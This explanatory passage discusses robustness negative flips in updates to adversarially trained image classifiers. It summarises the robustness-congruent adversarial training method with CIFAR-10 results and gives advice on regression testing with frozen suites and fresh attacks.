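Even when a strong fresh attack shows that the new version is more robust overall, that version may fail in cases that the old one withstood. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) calls these cases robustness negative flips. They differ from the ordinary negative flips that DRFuzz searches for because each version is attacked separately, and only the attack on the new one succeeds.

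For $m$ test images, let $x'_j$ be image $j$ after an attack on the old network, and $x''_j$ the same image after a separate attack on the new network. With $\hat{y}$ for a network's predicted label and $y_j$ for the true one, the rate is

$$\mathrm{RNF} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_{old}(x'_j)=y_j \;\text{ and }\; \hat{y}_{new}(x''_j)\ne y_j\big]$$

The two altered images usually differ, so this isn't the result of a frozen suite. Only the original images stay the same.

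The researchers compared seven published CIFAR-10 networks with various architectures, all trained to resist attacks. They attacked 2,000 test images using 50-step PGD with a maximum perturbation of 8/255. Even when the new network was more robust overall, roughly 2% to 6% of images were robustness negative flips, meaning that the old network withstood the attack on them but the new one did not.

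In one update, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.30% of images were robustness negative flips, meaning that the old network had resisted the attack on them and the new one didn't. On 2,000 images, that is 126 negative flips. For the error rate to fall as it did, another 144 images must have changed in the opposite direction, so the result changed on 270 images for a net improvement of 18.

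Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the update. The study used one published copy of each network, so we can't tell how many results would change if the developers just retrained the old design. For some images, the attack may also have missed a perturbation that would have fooled the old network. A stronger attack would show that both versions fail on those images.

### Training the new version to keep the old one's strengths

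Angioni and colleagues tried to reduce the flips with robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT). It starts from a new network that developers have already trained, $f_{src}$, and fine-tunes a copy of it, $f$, by minimising

$$\sum_i \max_{x'_i}\Big[\gamma L(f(x'_i),y_i) + \alpha D(f(x'_i),f_{src}(x'_i)) + \beta\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_{old}(x'_i)=y_i]\,D(f(x'_i),f_{old}(x'_i))\Big]$$

The maximum covers all altered images $x'_i$ within the perturbation budget, so training searches for the worst allowed change to each image. $L$ is the usual loss for a wrong answer. $D$ is half the squared distance between two networks' final scores, before conversion to probabilities. The $\alpha$ term keeps the fine-tuned network close to the new network it started from. The $\beta$ term pulls it towards the old network, but only on altered images that the old network labels correctly. The weights $\alpha$,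 $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1.

The researchers compared RCAT with two simpler methods. Positive-congruent training (PCT) fine-tunes the new network on ordinary images and encourages it to match the old network's outputs, especially where those were correct. PCAT does the same with adversarial images. The table gives averages, in percent of test images, over ten updates. The researchers chose updates that improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness but had relatively many robustness negative flips.

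| Method | Ordinary negative flips | Error rate under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the old network without fine-tuning | 2.9 | 39.2 | 4.9 |
| PCT | 1.3 | 54.3 | 16.0 |
| PCAT | 1.7 | 43.6 | 7.1 |
| RCAT | 1.9 | 39.5 | 4.7 |

PCT produced the fewest ordinary negative flips and by far the most robustness negative flips. In the worst case, it reduced ordinary negative flips from 3.27% to 1.12% while raising the error rate under attack from 40.65% to 84.05%. A team that tested only on unaltered images would have thought this update was a success.

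RCAT avoided that damage, but its effect on robustness was small. On average, it reduced robustness negative flips by 0.18 percentage points, or about four images in 2,000, though it increased them in three of the ten updates. It more clearly reduced ordinary negative flips. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that the method only mitigates robustness regression.

### Catching regressions and estimating vulnerability

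A frozen suite is the right tool for catching regressions in known cases, but it must include cases that an earlier version got right. If version 2 passes 700 of version 1's failures and version 3 fails 40 of those 700, the team has found 40 regressions. The team can also catch others by storing unaltered images that version 1 labelled correctly and attacked images that failed to fool version 1.

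To catch robustness negative flips, where the old version withstands attacks on an image but the new one doesn't, the team can keep a fixed list of original images and generate new attacks on them for each version. Comparing the results image by image can reveal losses that don't show up in the average. The team should use the same attack settings for both versions, and if it later adopts a stronger attack, it should run that on the old version too.

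A fresh attack is the right way to estimate how vulnerable the new version is. If the new search starts from the old tests, as Tseng and colleagues started from the original Go adversary, the team should also try other starting points. A search that begins with an old weakness may keep finding variations of it and miss a different one. For example, the adversary that tricked KataGo into giving away stones came from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before it had learned the cyclic attack.
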